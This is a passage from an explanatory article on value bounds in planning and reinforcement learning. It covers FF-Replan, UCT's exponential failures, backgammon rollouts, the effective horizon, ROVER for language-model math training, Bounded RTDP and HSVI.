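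A* can also start with an estimate that is far too optimistic, but it corrects the estimate when it works out the true consequences. This planner never does, because under its simplified rules the gamble yields 100. The assumption would be harmless if the agent could repeat the gamble without penalty until it won, since it would get its 100 after ten tries on average. The assumption does harm when a failure carries a large penalty or prevents another try.

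*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner that relies on such assumptions. It replaces each random action with actions whose results are certain, finds a plan with FF, a fast planner for deterministic problems, and carries it out. When something unexpected happens, it makes a new plan under the same assumptions. One version keeps only the most likely result of each action. Another turns every possible result into a separate action, so the planner can choose any of them.

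The version that used only the most likely results won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. When Yoon and colleagues ran the version that used all results on the 2006 competition's problems, it did better overall than every entrant. Many of those entrants calculated with the true probabilities but were too slow for the larger problems. Yoon and colleagues attribute the success partly to the choice of problems, since bad luck had severe consequences in only a few of them.

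Their results on four problems from 2004 show where the assumptions fail. The numbers are successes in 30 trials:

| Problem | Can the agent get stuck for good? | Most likely result | Any result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive with a risk of flat tyres, help available by phone | No | 30 | 30 |
| Drive with a risk of flat tyres, spares on one route only | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Tower of Hanoi with a risky double move | Yes | 0 | 11 |
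| Travel where each action rarely takes effect | No | 0 | 30 |

The two driving problems are similar, except that in one the agent can phone for a spare tyre. Without that option, both versions mostly failed, while another planner succeeded in all 30 trials. In the travel problem, the agent has to repeat each action until it works. The version that assumes each action has its most likely result is pessimistic here, because it assumes that the action never works, so it finds no plan. The other version is optimistic, so it keeps trying.

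*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) describes when ignoring probabilities does harm. According to the summary in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), the problem must have more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it follows. The problem must also have a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing differently, with some chance of reaching the goal under either choice.

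The simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help always works. Climbing down is quicker but carries a 40% risk of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely result of each action ignores the fall and climbs down. A planner that can choose any result for each action and looks for the shortest plan also climbs down.

Little and Thiebaux found that a third method chooses to call for help. It gives each result a cost equal to minus the logarithm of its probability, so the lowest-cost plan is the one most likely to go exactly as intended. Climbing safely has a cost of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, while calling for help has a cost of 0. But this method ignores other ways an action could succeed. Suppose one action has ten equally likely results that all lead to the goal, and another has a single result that reaches it, with probability 50%. The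 method compares 10% with 50% and chooses the second action, even though the first always succeeds.

Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) note in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* that planners of this kind can do arbitrarily worse than the best plan. As a compromise, they suggest a planner that allows for a limited number of unlikely results and assumes no more will follow. With a limit of zero and one likely result per action, this planner is the version of FF-Replan that won in 2004. Raising the limit to one makes the planner on the roof take the possible fall into account.

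Another repair they describe, FF-Hindsight, draws many complete futures at random, makes a plan for each, and averages the results. The gamble pays 100 in a tenth of these futures, so its estimate is 10, and the planner takes the sure 50. The estimate can still be too high because each plan uses knowledge of the future, like the bettor who could foresee the coin.

### When the bonus is not an upper bound

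Some search methods estimate values from random trials, so they need a bonus to make their estimates optimistic. The best known is UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006. It repeatedly runs from the start of a tree of choices to an end and records the reward. At each point it takes the branch with the highest

average reward so far + √(2 ln p / n)

where n is the number of trials through that branch and p is the number through the point before it. The formula comes from bandit problems, where each option has fixed odds. There, the sum is very likely to be above the option's true average.

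In a tree, a branch's average reward plus its exploration bonus may not be an upper bound on the branch's value. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) points out that the rewards behind a branch depend on choices further down, which change as the search proceeds. The branch's value is what the best of those choices would give, but the average includes all the bad choices the search has made there. The bonus accounts only for chance variation in the rewards, so it may be too small to make up for those bad choices.

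They demonstrate the problem with a chain of choices. In a ten-step version, the agent can leave or go on at each step. Leaving earns a reward of 0.9 at the first step, 0.8 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. The best plan is to go on at all ten steps, which earns 1.

Before the search finds the reward of 1, continuing at the first step can't average more than 0.8, so UCT tries it less and less often. After 10,000 trials, UCT's estimate for continuing, including the bonus, is about 0.94. The true value is 1, so the estimate is no longer an upper bound. The same happens at the following steps, and the search has to pick the action with the lower average many times in a row to reach the end.

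Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, derive a minimum for the number of trials this takes. If a point in a chain of D steps needs m visits, the point before it needs at least

exp(m / 2D²)

Once m is large enough, each step back towards the start adds another exponential to the number of trials required. For ten steps, the inequalities give more than 10⁷⁵ trials before the first reward of 1, compared with 1,024 trials to try every sequence of ten binary choices.

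Enlarging the bonus by replacing 2 ln p with √p helps, but not enough, because the number of visits roughly squares at each step back. The 2007 paper gave a minimum of 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ trials for a chain of 20 steps, but its proof added the exponents as 1 + 2 + 3 + … when repeated squaring gives 1 + 2 + 4 + …. Orseau and Munos corrected this and still found that a chain of 25 steps needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ trials, while a search that tries everything needs 2²⁵, about 34 million.

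They proved a similar result for the search rule in the Go program AlphaGo and its successors, which needs at least 2²⁰⁴⁸ trials when the problem is 20 steps long. The proof assumes that the program's neural network assigns equal probability to the two choices and that values are plain averages of the rewards. A trained network that assigns higher probability to good moves makes such a failure less likely, which may be partly why these programs play so well. The result also doesn't apply to a search that records the endings it has reached and never repeats them.

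UCT eventually finds the best choice because the bonus of a neglected branch keeps growing. *POLY-HOOT* notes that the original proof of convergence relied on an assumption that is unlikely to hold in general, and that Shah and colleagues gave a full analysis in 2019 for a larger bonus. However, eventual convergence does not rule out a wait of 2¹⁰²⁴ trials.

Coquelin and Munos explain that UCT explores too little because its bounds aren't true upper bounds. They call it "too optimistic", though by the definition of an upper bound it isn't optimistic enough. One of their repairs multiplies the exploration bonus by a factor that grows about 2.4 times with each remaining step. This makes the bounds valid with high probability, but also very loose. Even if every ending on one side of the tree had a reward of 1 and every ending on the other side had 0, the search would divide its trials almost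 evenly for a time that grows exponentially with the depth.

Their other repair keeps the small bonus but applies it only to the endings, where the odds are fixed. Each earlier point takes the highest bound among the branches that follow it, instead of an average. A* and real-time dynamic programming also carry the best bound back in this way, so bad choices further down don't lower the estimate of a good branch. An untried ending has an infinite bound, so on the chain this search reaches the 1 after trying each ending at most once. A full tree of depth D has 2ᴰ endings, and the regret bound grows in proportion to that number, which is about a million at depth 20 and about 10¹⁵ at depth 50.

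## When is the value of a poor policy a good enough guide?

The value of a poor policy is a lower bound on V*. Even when it is far too low, the best action may still have the highest estimate. This happens in many tasks, even if every later choice is random. The chains that defeat UCT are an exception, because averaging in the results of bad later choices makes the best branch look worse than it is, so it no longer ranks first.

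An agent that can simulate its task can measure these values with rollouts. For each action available now, it simulates taking that action and then following a simple base policy to the end. It averages each action's returns over many simulations and takes the action with the highest average. After the real move, it repeats the process from the new state.

Suppose a driver on a straight road has parcels for houses 1 km east, 5 km east and 2 km west. The base policy is always to drive to the nearest remaining house. It goes to the house 1 km east, then west, then back east, for a total of 11 km. Rollouts compare the three possible first stops:

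| First stop | Total distance if the driver then always goes to the nearest house |
|---|---|
| 1 km east | 11 km |
| 2 km west | 9 km |
| 5 km east | 12 km |

The driver goes west first and takes the shortest route, which is 9 km. One simulation per stop is enough here because nothing is random.

If the average simulated returns are exact, rollouts never do worse than the base policy. The base policy's value is a lower bound on the optimal value, and choosing the action with the highest average return at each step can only match or improve on it. With too few simulations, the averages are noisy, and the agent may pick a worse action by chance.

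### Rollouts in backgammon

The term "rollout" comes from backgammon, where it means playing a position to the end many times with different dice. Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, used rollouts to choose moves on a parallel supercomputer. A win is worth 1, 2 or 3 points, and candidate moves often differ by only about 0.01 points. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so telling such moves apart takes 10,000 or more games per move. The program saved time by dropping moves that were clearly worse than the best one or practically tied with it. Even so, the base player had to make about a million decisions for each real move.

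Tesauro and Galperin tried base players of very different strength. The strongest was TD-Gammon, a neural network that had learned by playing against itself. The table shows the average number of points each player lost per move through bad choices, on a set of about 800 test positions:

| Base player | Loss without rollouts | Loss with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Simple network with added noise (beginner) | 0.067 | 0.018 |
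| Simple network (weak intermediate) | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Simple network with extra features | 0.029 | 0.0075 |
| TD-Gammon | 0.012 | 0.0018 |

Rollouts reduced every player's losses by a factor of 2.5 to 6.6. But the random player with rollouts still lost about twice as much per move as the beginner network without them. In full games, the weak intermediate network lost to TD-Gammon by 0.52 points per game on its own and by 0.01 with rollouts.

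TD-Gammon was too slow to play each simulated game to the end, so its rollouts stopped after seven steps and used the network's own estimate of the position reached. The loss of 0.0018 per move may be too low, because Tesauro and Galperin graded the test moves with rollouts by the same network. A smaller network with rollouts of eleven steps lost 0.0032 per move, less than the 0.005 to 0.006 they estimated for the best human players.

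The guarantee only partly covers these games. The base player moved for both sides in each rollout, so the averages measure how good a move is against an opponent who plays like the base player. In *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, an earlier account of the method, Galperin (1994) reports that a player with rollouts beat its own base player 75% of the time. Galperin also warned that the method may fail if the base player systematically overlooks an important strategy. For example, if it never builds a blockade, its rollouts undervalue moves that prepare one and underrate the danger of an opponent's blockade.

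### Random play as a guide in video games

Random play is a much better guide in many video games. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) assembled 155 deterministic tasks lasting between 10 and 200 steps. Of these, 67 came from Atari games, 55 from a set of computer-generated game levels, and 33 from small grid puzzles. For each task, they used a program to list every state, sometimes tens of millions, so that they could calculate the exact values of a policy that picks every action at random.

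In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent that always takes the action with the highest random-policy value plays perfectly. The researchers also trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on each task for 5 million steps:

| Is the greedy choice on random-policy values optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks where this greedy choice is optimal and 29% of the others. This is probably because PPO explores by acting randomly, so it can find a good first action early if that action leads to more reward even when the later actions are poor.

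The 24 tasks in the top right show that exact values can be correct but of little use to a learner. For example, suppose a lock has three buttons and opens only after the right sequence of 20 presses. Under random play, the right first press has a value of 1/3¹⁹, or about one in a billion, and the wrong ones have a value of zero. Acting greedily on these values is optimal. But an agent estimating the values from rollouts would need about a billion rollouts to see the lock open once.

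### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues measure this difficulty with a simple algorithm, GORP (greedy over random policy). It tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random playouts to the end of the task, and averages the returns. It keeps the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the process for the next step. With A actions and a task of T steps, GORP takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience.

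For each k, let mₖ be the smallest number of playouts with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The effective horizon is

H = the smallest value of k + log mₖ / log A, over all k

and the experience needed is T²Aᴴ. The logarithm converts playouts into steps of lookahead, because multiplying the playouts by A costs as much as looking one step further. For example, suppose there are four actions, and GORP needs 64 playouts if k is 1 but only 4 if k is 2. The two totals are 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 1 = 3, so H is 3. If the task lasts 50 steps, GORP needs 50² × 4³ = 160,000 steps of experience.

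For the lock, H is about as long as the whole task. If every correct press earned a reward of 1 immediately, H would be short. It would still be short if the total reward came only after the last press, because the random playouts run to the end. In that delayed version, an agent that looked only a few steps ahead and assigned zero value to everything after them would see no difference between the buttons.

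For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO solves this task in fewer than 1.5 million steps, although the worst case for a task of its size is more than 10²⁵. Across the tasks that PPO solved, the amount of experience predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount PPO needed, and the prediction was typically off by a factor of 31. Of four earlier bounds, the one with the best correlation reached 0.69 and was typically off by a factor of 110,000. Calculating H requires a full list of the task's states, so H is more useful for explaining why an algorithm succeeded than for deciding in advance whether to use that algorithm.

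GORP learns a fixed sequence of actions, which works only if nothing is random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) changed the 155 tasks so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the changed tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values still got at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible return to the best. Many of the others needed only one to four extra steps of lookahead.

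In these tasks an agent may never see the same state twice, so it can't average many playouts from one state. The researchers instead trained a neural network to predict the random policy's return from any state. Their algorithm, SQIRL, solved 69 of the 155 tasks, compared with 26 for GORP, 76 for DQN (another standard algorithm) and 96 for PPO. SQIRL never solved a task on which both PPO and DQN failed. The researchers tuned SQIRL's lookahead and amount of data separately for each task, so the comparison favours it somewhat.

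The definition of the effective horizon changes too. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, and Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best in any state, the new horizon is the smallest value of

k + log(1/Δ²) / log A

The square appears because an agent needs four times as many samples to detect a difference half as large.

### Correct answers in a tree of text

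In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply random-policy values to language models that solve mathematics problems. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. He and colleagues prove that always choosing the action with the highest random-policy value is optimal in this setting.

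A random policy has some chance of producing every possible continuation, so a branch has a positive value exactly when it contains a correct answer. If a correct answer is within reach, at least one first token has a positive value, and the greedy agent takes such a token. The same is true at every later step. The text has a maximum length, so the agent eventually reaches a correct answer.

He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the same paper, illustrate this with three-letter strings made from A, B, C and D. Four of the 64 strings are correct: ACD, BDC, CAB and DBA. Each first letter leads to 16 strings, one of them correct, so each has a value of 1/16. After A, the letter C has a value of 1/4 and the others have a value of 0. After AC, the letter D has a value of 1. The greedy agent can start with any letter and still finish with a correct string.

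The theorem assumes that the states form a tree, so that no two paths lead to the same state, but the proof holds without this assumption as long as every path ends. It also extends beyond random play, because any policy that gives every token a nonzero probability has positive values in exactly the same states as random play. Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so choosing greedily on the exact values of the model's own policy would also be optimal.

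The proof works only if all successes have the same reward. Suppose branch X has ten continuations, one with a reward of 1 and nine with a reward of 0, and every continuation of branch Y has a reward of 0.5. Random play averages 0.1 in X and 0.5 in Y, so the greedy agent takes Y and gets 0.5, although it could have got 1 in X. A grader that gives half marks for partly correct solutions could create this situation.

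The outcome of each action must also be certain. If every continuation of Y gives a reward of 1 or 0 on the toss of a coin, all final rewards are again 0 or 1, but Y still has a value of 0.5 and still ranks above X. He et al. acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold when a model calls outside tools or gets feedback during the task.

### Repairing the estimate

One more step of lookahead solves the problem with X and Y, because it finds the continuation that has a reward of 1. A better base policy also solves it if it picks that continuation more than half the time, because the value of X under that policy is then above 0.5.

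Sometimes an agent has to look ahead to the last step of a task to choose correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with a task in which one sequence of actions gives a reward of 1 at the last step, while a different first action gives 0.75 immediately and nothing afterwards. With two actions and ten steps, the right first action is worth 1/512 if the agent follows a random policy afterwards. Each extra step of lookahead doubles this value. It reaches only 0.5 with nine steps of lookahead, so the agent takes the 0.75 unless it looks all ten steps ahead.

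Another fix is to improve the base policy in rounds. Once inside X, the greedy agent picks the continuation with a reward of 1, because the others give no reward. If this greedy policy becomes the new base policy, the value of X rises from 0.1 to 1, and the agent takes X in the next round. This method, called policy iteration, reaches an optimal policy if the agent calculates exact values for every state and repeats the rounds until nothing changes.

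Policy iteration with rollouts takes a lot of computation. In backgammon, a second round would use the player with rollouts as the base player. Each of that player's decisions takes about a million simpler decisions, so one real move in the second round would take about a million million of them. Tesauro and Galperin proposed training the network on the results of rollouts instead, so that a fast base player gains some of the improvement.

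### How ROVER departs from the theorem

For real text, random-policy values are far too small to estimate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance that a random policy produces a particular 100-token solution is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. He and colleagues therefore make large changes in their practical training method, ROVER (random policy valuation for diverse reasoning).

ROVER samples answers from the language model itself. Its value for a token is the change in the logarithm of the token's probability since the current round of training began. For every token in a sampled answer, training moves this value towards

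the answer's reward − the average reward of all sampled answers to the problem + the average value of all possible next tokens

Only the last term comes from the theorem, since one calculates the value of random play by averaging over all next actions. But this term no longer measures the chance that random text ends in a correct answer. It is zero when a round begins, because no probability has changed yet. Later it is positive where the model has moved closer to giving all next tokens equal probability, and negative where it has moved further away. ROVER also samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, while the agent in the theorem always takes the action with the highest value.

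The method works well in He and colleagues' tests. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on problems from three mathematics competitions. In the 2026 version by He and colleagues, the results are:

| Training method | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0% | 48.0% |
| Best standard method | 14.4% | 55.2% |
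| ROVER | 22.6% | 72.0% |

The gain was much smaller for a model half the size. On average across seven sets of questions, the smaller model solved 36.5% in one attempt with ROVER and 35.3% with the best standard method. The larger model solved 48.4% and 41.1%, respectively.

When the researchers removed the average over next tokens, the model's answers became shorter and less varied, and, given many attempts at each problem, it solved far fewer problems than it did with the average. This suggests the average helps mainly by keeping the model from settling on a few ways of answering. The results support ROVER as a training method for fairly small models, but they don't test the theorem, because ROVER never estimates the values the theorem is about.

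### Distrust of one's own later choices

A person who expects to choose badly later is also judging the present by the value of a poor policy. The review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* describes how Zorowitz and colleagues used this idea to model anxiety disorders. A standard agent values a state by the best action available there. In their model, the value is

(1 − β) × value of the best action + β × value of the worst action

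where β expresses how strongly the person expects to fail at avoiding danger later.

Suppose someone can stay at home, for a reward of 0, or visit a café, for a reward of 1. From the café they can go home or walk on to a street corner. From the corner they can go home or walk on to the kerb of a busy road, where they can go home or step into the traffic, for a reward of −10. A person who trusts their own choices values the visit at 1, because they will simply go home afterwards. With β = 0.5 and no discounting, the values are:

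| Place | Best action | Worst action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Corner | 0 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Café | 0 | −2.5 | −1.25 |

The visit is now worth 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so the person stays at home. Their only mistake is about what they would do next, since they judged the traffic and the café correctly. That mistake makes a place three decisions away from the danger look dangerous.

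These values are correct for someone who takes the worst action half the time, so they are a lower bound on V*. The person chooses greedily using these values and, as with any rollout, does at least as well as the policy they fear they will follow. But the person misses a reward of 1 and never learns that they would have come home safely, just as the pessimist in the running example never learned what D was worth.

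Zorowitz and colleagues' simulations reproduce exaggerated fear, its spread to distant situations and persistent avoidance. They also reproduce anxious people's tendency to stop early in a game where players earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts. In the model, a player with a high β stops early because they expect to pump too often later.

The model implies that anxiety should affect a decision only when later choices matter. An experiment in which people collected points while a virtual predator approached fits this. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators, which left time for further decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. The same pattern could arise if people trusted their own later choices but expected events outside their control to thwart them, because this belief, like distrust of one's own choices, lowers the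 value of situations that depend on a later escape.

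## What do an upper and a lower bound give a planner together?

With both bounds, a planner has a range for each action that contains its true value. It can drop an action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound, search where the ranges are widest, and stop when the range for the best return is narrow enough.

In the running example, A is worth exactly 5, B between 6 and 8, C between 1 and 12, and D between 3 and 11. The best return is therefore between 6, the highest lower bound, and 12, the highest upper bound, which leaves a gap of 6. The planner drops A at once, because B is worth at least 6. After that it always examines the action with the highest upper bound, which means working out what follows that action:

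| Step | B | C | D | Best return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop A | 6 to 8 | 1 to 12 | 3 to 11 | 6 to 12 | 6 |
| Examine C | 6 to 8 | 3 | 3 to 11 | 6 to 11 | 5 |
| Examine D | 6 to 8 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

As with upper bounds alone, the planner examines C and D but never B. With lower bounds as well, if it runs out of time after examining C, it can take B with a guarantee of losing at most 11 − 6 = 5. The actual loss is 3. The planner also may not need D's exact value, because D must be the best action once its lower bound passes 8.

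With only one bound, it is hard to know when to stop iterating. Many programs start from zero and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values barely change. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, show that this method can stop too early. In their example, each attempt at a task has a 10% chance of success and a 10% chance of final failure, and otherwise the agent tries again, so the true probability of success is 0.5. The calculation stopped at 0.42, an error of 0.08, because the last change was 0.02, below the tolerance of 0.05.

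A second calculation that starts from above solves this, because the program can stop when the two meet. As a shortcut, Hartmanns and Kaminski guess an upper bound and update it once. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. A guess of 0.47 rose to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.47 = 0.476, so they discarded it. A later guess of 0.524 fell to 0.519, which proved that the true value is no higher than that.

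### One bound for searching, the other for acting

Planners with two bounds commonly use the upper bound to choose which actions to examine and the lower bound to choose which action to take. Smith and Simmons (2012) explain in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* that the search needs the upper bound because examining a bad action lowers its upper bound until another action has the highest one, but can only raise its lower bound. A search guided by the lower bound can therefore stay on the same action, which is why the pessimist in the running example never looked at D.

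However, acting on the upper bound can be arbitrarily bad. *Bounded Real-Time Dynamic Programming* (McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon, 2005) gives an example in which an agent can either attempt to reach the goal, at a cost of 10 and with a 10% chance of success, or stay where it is at a cost of 1. The best policy is to keep trying, which costs 100 on average. A planner that assumes it can choose the result of each attempt estimates the cost at 10. By that estimate, staying costs 1 + 10 = 11 and an attempt costs 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, so the agent stays, and it stays forever if it never corrects the estimate.

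Any pessimistic estimate avoids this, because it is at least 100. If the estimated cost is v, an attempt has a lower estimated cost than staying when 10 + 0.9v is less than 1 + v, that is, when v is above 90.

### Bounded RTDP, step by step

McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, Bounded RTDP, adds a pessimistic value for each state to real-time dynamic programming, which keeps only optimistic ones. It runs simulated trials from the starting state:

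1. In the current state, update both bounds by looking one step ahead, and pick the action with the highest upper bound.
2. For each possible next state, multiply its probability by the gap between its bounds. Pick the next state at random in proportion to these products.
3. End the trial when the products add up to only a small fraction of the gap at the start, between a tenth and a hundredth.
4. Go back through the visited states in reverse order and update both bounds again.
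5. Run more trials until the gap at the start is below a chosen tolerance. Then act greedily on the lower bound.

Suppose an action leads to state X with probability 80% and to state Y with probability 20%, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds is 1 at X and 16 at Y. An ordinary simulation would visit X four times out of five. Bounded RTDP weights each state by its probability times its gap, which gives 0.8 for X and 3.2 for Y, so it visits Y four times out of five.

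The guarantees require monotone bounds, which are bounds that an update never loosens. The lower bound must be improvable, which guarantees that an agent acting greedily on it earns at least L(s₀). The upper bound must meet the reverse condition:

U(s) ≥ the largest value of r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′) over all actions a

No policy earns more than U(s₀). Therefore

regret ≤ U(s₀) − L(s₀)

Hartmanns and Kaminski test their guesses against the condition on U. Updates preserve both conditions, so the planner can stop at any time with a known limit on its loss.

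A planner can get a first pessimistic bound from any policy whose worst case it knows, such as stopping and calling for help. McMahan and colleagues also designed a faster way to calculate a tighter one, and tested it on a simulated racetrack and a grid. The table shows expected costs from the start before any search:

| Task | Optimistic estimate | Best policy | Greedy policy on the pessimistic bound | Pessimistic bound |
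|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack, controls fail 20% of the time | 19 | 23 | 32 | 63 |
| Racetrack, 1% random moves | 19.0 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 26.9 |
| Grid, moves miss their target 20% of the time | 52 | 176 | 485 | 1,642 |
| Grid, 1% random moves | 63.0 | 116.7 | 117.1 | 182.1 |

The greedy policy's cost never exceeds the pessimistic bound, and in the third task it is less than a third of the bound. In the tasks with 1% random moves, the policy is almost optimal even though the bound is 35% to 56% too high.

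Bounded RTDP saved the most work in those same two tasks, where random moves can take the agent almost anywhere but it is very unlikely to reach most places. Two established planners, LRTDP and HDP, need accurate values in every state their policy might reach, so they visited all of those states. On the racetrack, Bounded RTDP visited 28% of the 21,559 states and brought the gap between its bounds within tolerance in only 10%. On the grid, it finished 6.4 times as fast as HDP when both started from calculated estimates, and 3.2 times as fast when neither did.

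### When the agent cannot see the state

An agent that can't see the state plans with a belief, which gives a probability for each possible state. Smith and Simmons's planner, HSVI, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every belief. It searches much like Bounded RTDP, but picks the next observation that contributes most to the remaining gap rather than a random one. It also allows wider gaps further ahead, because discounting shrinks their effect. With γ = 0.95, an allowed gap of 1 at the start becomes 2.8 after 20 steps.

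Such planners can get their starting bounds from two simple calculations. QMDP gives an upper bound by assuming that the agent will see the true state after one step. A blind policy, which repeats one action whatever the agent observes, gives a lower bound. An agent that acts on only one of these bounds can make mistakes typical of that bound.

Suppose we add a free "wait" action to the Tiger problem, set γ to 0.95, and end the task when the agent opens a door. An agent that knew where the tiger was would collect 10. QMDP therefore values waiting at 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and listening at −1 + 9.5 = 8.5, while opening a door at random is worth −45. An agent using QMDP waits, learns nothing, and so keeps waiting forever. The best policy listens until the agent has heard the tiger behind one door three more times than behind the other, and is worth about 3.8.

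(Without the free wait, the QMDP agent would play this game perfectly. It would listen because that is the cheapest way to delay, and by the time opening a door looked better, it would be 99.5% sure.)

A blind policy's value leaves out what the agent could learn. The best blind policy waits forever and has a value of 0. An agent that uses blind policies as its estimate doesn't listen either, because listening has a reward of −1 and opening a door after a single answer is still worth −6.5.

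So either bound alone makes the agent wait. Together they place the value of the starting position between 0 and 9.5, and this gap makes the planner keep searching. An update gives waiting an upper bound of 0.95 × 9.5 = 9.03, and further updates lower it to 8.57, 8.15 and 7.74. Listening now has the higher upper bound, 8.03, so the planner searches what follows listening. After two answers that agree, opening the other door is worth 6.68. Backing this value up to the start raises the lower bound there from 0 to about 2.5, and an agent that acts on that bound now listens.

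This works because discounting lowers the total with each wait. Without discounting, the total for waiting would stay at 10 however often the planner updated it. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) adapts HSVI to undiscounted problems with a target to reach. The adapted algorithm calculates the upper bound from paths that first lead to the edge of the explored region, so paths that only go in circles don't count towards it.

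*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) describes a tighter upper bound, the fast informed bound, which partly accounts for noise in the observations. In effect, it assumes that the agent learns its state one step late. That doesn't help in the Tiger problem, because the tiger never moves, so learning where it was a step ago reveals where it is now. Each round also takes longer than a round of QMDP, by a factor of the number of actions times the number of observations.

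### What the pair achieved in tests

On three standard tests where an agent must reach a goal or catch a moving target, QMDP on its own succeeded in 47%, 26% and 17% of trials, while HSVI succeeded in every trial. Smith and Simmons also compared HSVI with PBVI, a planner that keeps only a lower bound. On a navigation task with 61 states, the two took about the same time to reach the same quality. On Tag, the 870-state pursuit task, HSVI took 39 seconds and PBVI about 50 hours. Smith and Simmons read some of PBVI's times off published graphs, so these comparisons are approximate.

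Ross and colleagues tested which parts of the search rule matter. In their task, RockSample, a rover crosses a grid with eight rocks. It earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving on the far side. It can check a rock from a distance with a noisy sensor. Every rule had one second per move and started from the same QMDP and blind-policy bounds:

| Where the planner searches next | Average return |
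|---|---|
| Largest gap × chance of getting there, under any action it has not dropped | 7.35 |
| Largest gap, only under actions with the highest upper bound | 18.43 |
| Largest gap × chance of getting there, only under actions with the highest upper bound | 20.75 |

The planner in the first row never checked a rock. Driving has a certain result, so the position it leads to keeps its full weight, while a check has two possible results that each get only half. The planner therefore used its second of planning time to examine ways to drive, and the rover went straight to the exit, which is worth 10 × 0.95⁶ = 7.35. A wide gap between the bounds is a poor guide to what to examine unless the planner also takes into account which actions might be best.

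### When two bounds are not worth the work

When both bounds are loose, the actions' value ranges overlap and the planner can rule out few actions. Ross and colleagues changed RockSample so that the rover gets a noisy reading of every rock after every action. With seven rocks, there are 128 possible observations per step. In one second, even the best search rule narrowed the gap between the bounds by only 13%, versus 52% in the original task. Its return was 23.4, compared with 20.6 for a plain one-step lookahead that took a quarter of the time.

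Better starting bounds help, but they take longer to compute. In the original RockSample, the blind-policy bound took 4 seconds, and a tighter one from PBVI took 40 minutes. The tighter bound raised the return of the best search rule from 20.75 to 21.37. The return of the rule that had never checked a rock rose much more, from 7.35 to 19.09. In a larger version of the task, a tighter bound made a large difference when the planner had less than a second per move, but no significant difference when it had longer.

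Updating the upper bound also takes a lot of computation. In HSVI, each update requires solving several linear programs and often takes longer than updating the lower bound, which is why HSVI gained nothing over PBVI on the small navigation task. If a planner samples only some of the possible observations to save time, its bounds are no longer guaranteed to hold, so it may drop the best action.

A planner that drops an action only when its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound can spend time proving what is already very likely. Suppose one action is worth between 6 and 8 and another between 1 and 6.5. If all values in each range are equally likely, the second action has only about a 1% chance of being better, but the planner can't drop it yet. In *B3RTDP*, Adalgeirsson and Breazeal (2022) drop an action once the estimated probability that another is better passes a threshold.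 They report higher returns in less time than SARSOP, a leading planner, on Tag and RockSample. However, the planner is no longer guaranteed to keep the best action, since true values need not be spread evenly over their ranges.

The gap between an action's bounds may also be irrelevant to the decision. If one action is worth between 20 and 90 and all others at most 10, narrowing the first range does not change which action is best. Sanner, Goetschalckx and colleagues therefore treat the bounds as describing a probability distribution and guide the search by how valuable better information would be.

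### Bounds for an agent that is still learning

An agent can also use the two bounds to correct its value estimates while it learns. In Q-learning, an agent estimates action values from experience, without knowing the probabilities. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. These estimates can stay far from the true values for a long time.

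*Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* applies to tasks where the agent knows what each chance event would do, but not how likely it is. A car-sharing company, for example, can work out where its cars will be after any given day's demand, without knowing what demand to expect. After each ordinary update, the agent does three more things:

1. It draws a sequence of future events from those it has recorded.
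2. It calculates the best return for someone who knew the sequence in advance, and the return of its own current policy on the same sequence. Both calculations include the penalty that offsets the advantage of knowing the future.
3. It averages the results into a running upper and lower bound for the action. If the action's value lies outside them, it moves the value to the nearer bound.

For example, if the bounds are 5 and 9 and Q-learning gives 4, the agent uses 5. The penalty depends on the current action values, so better values give tighter bounds, which in turn improve the values. Using the same sequence for both calculations ensures that the lower bound never exceeds the upper one.

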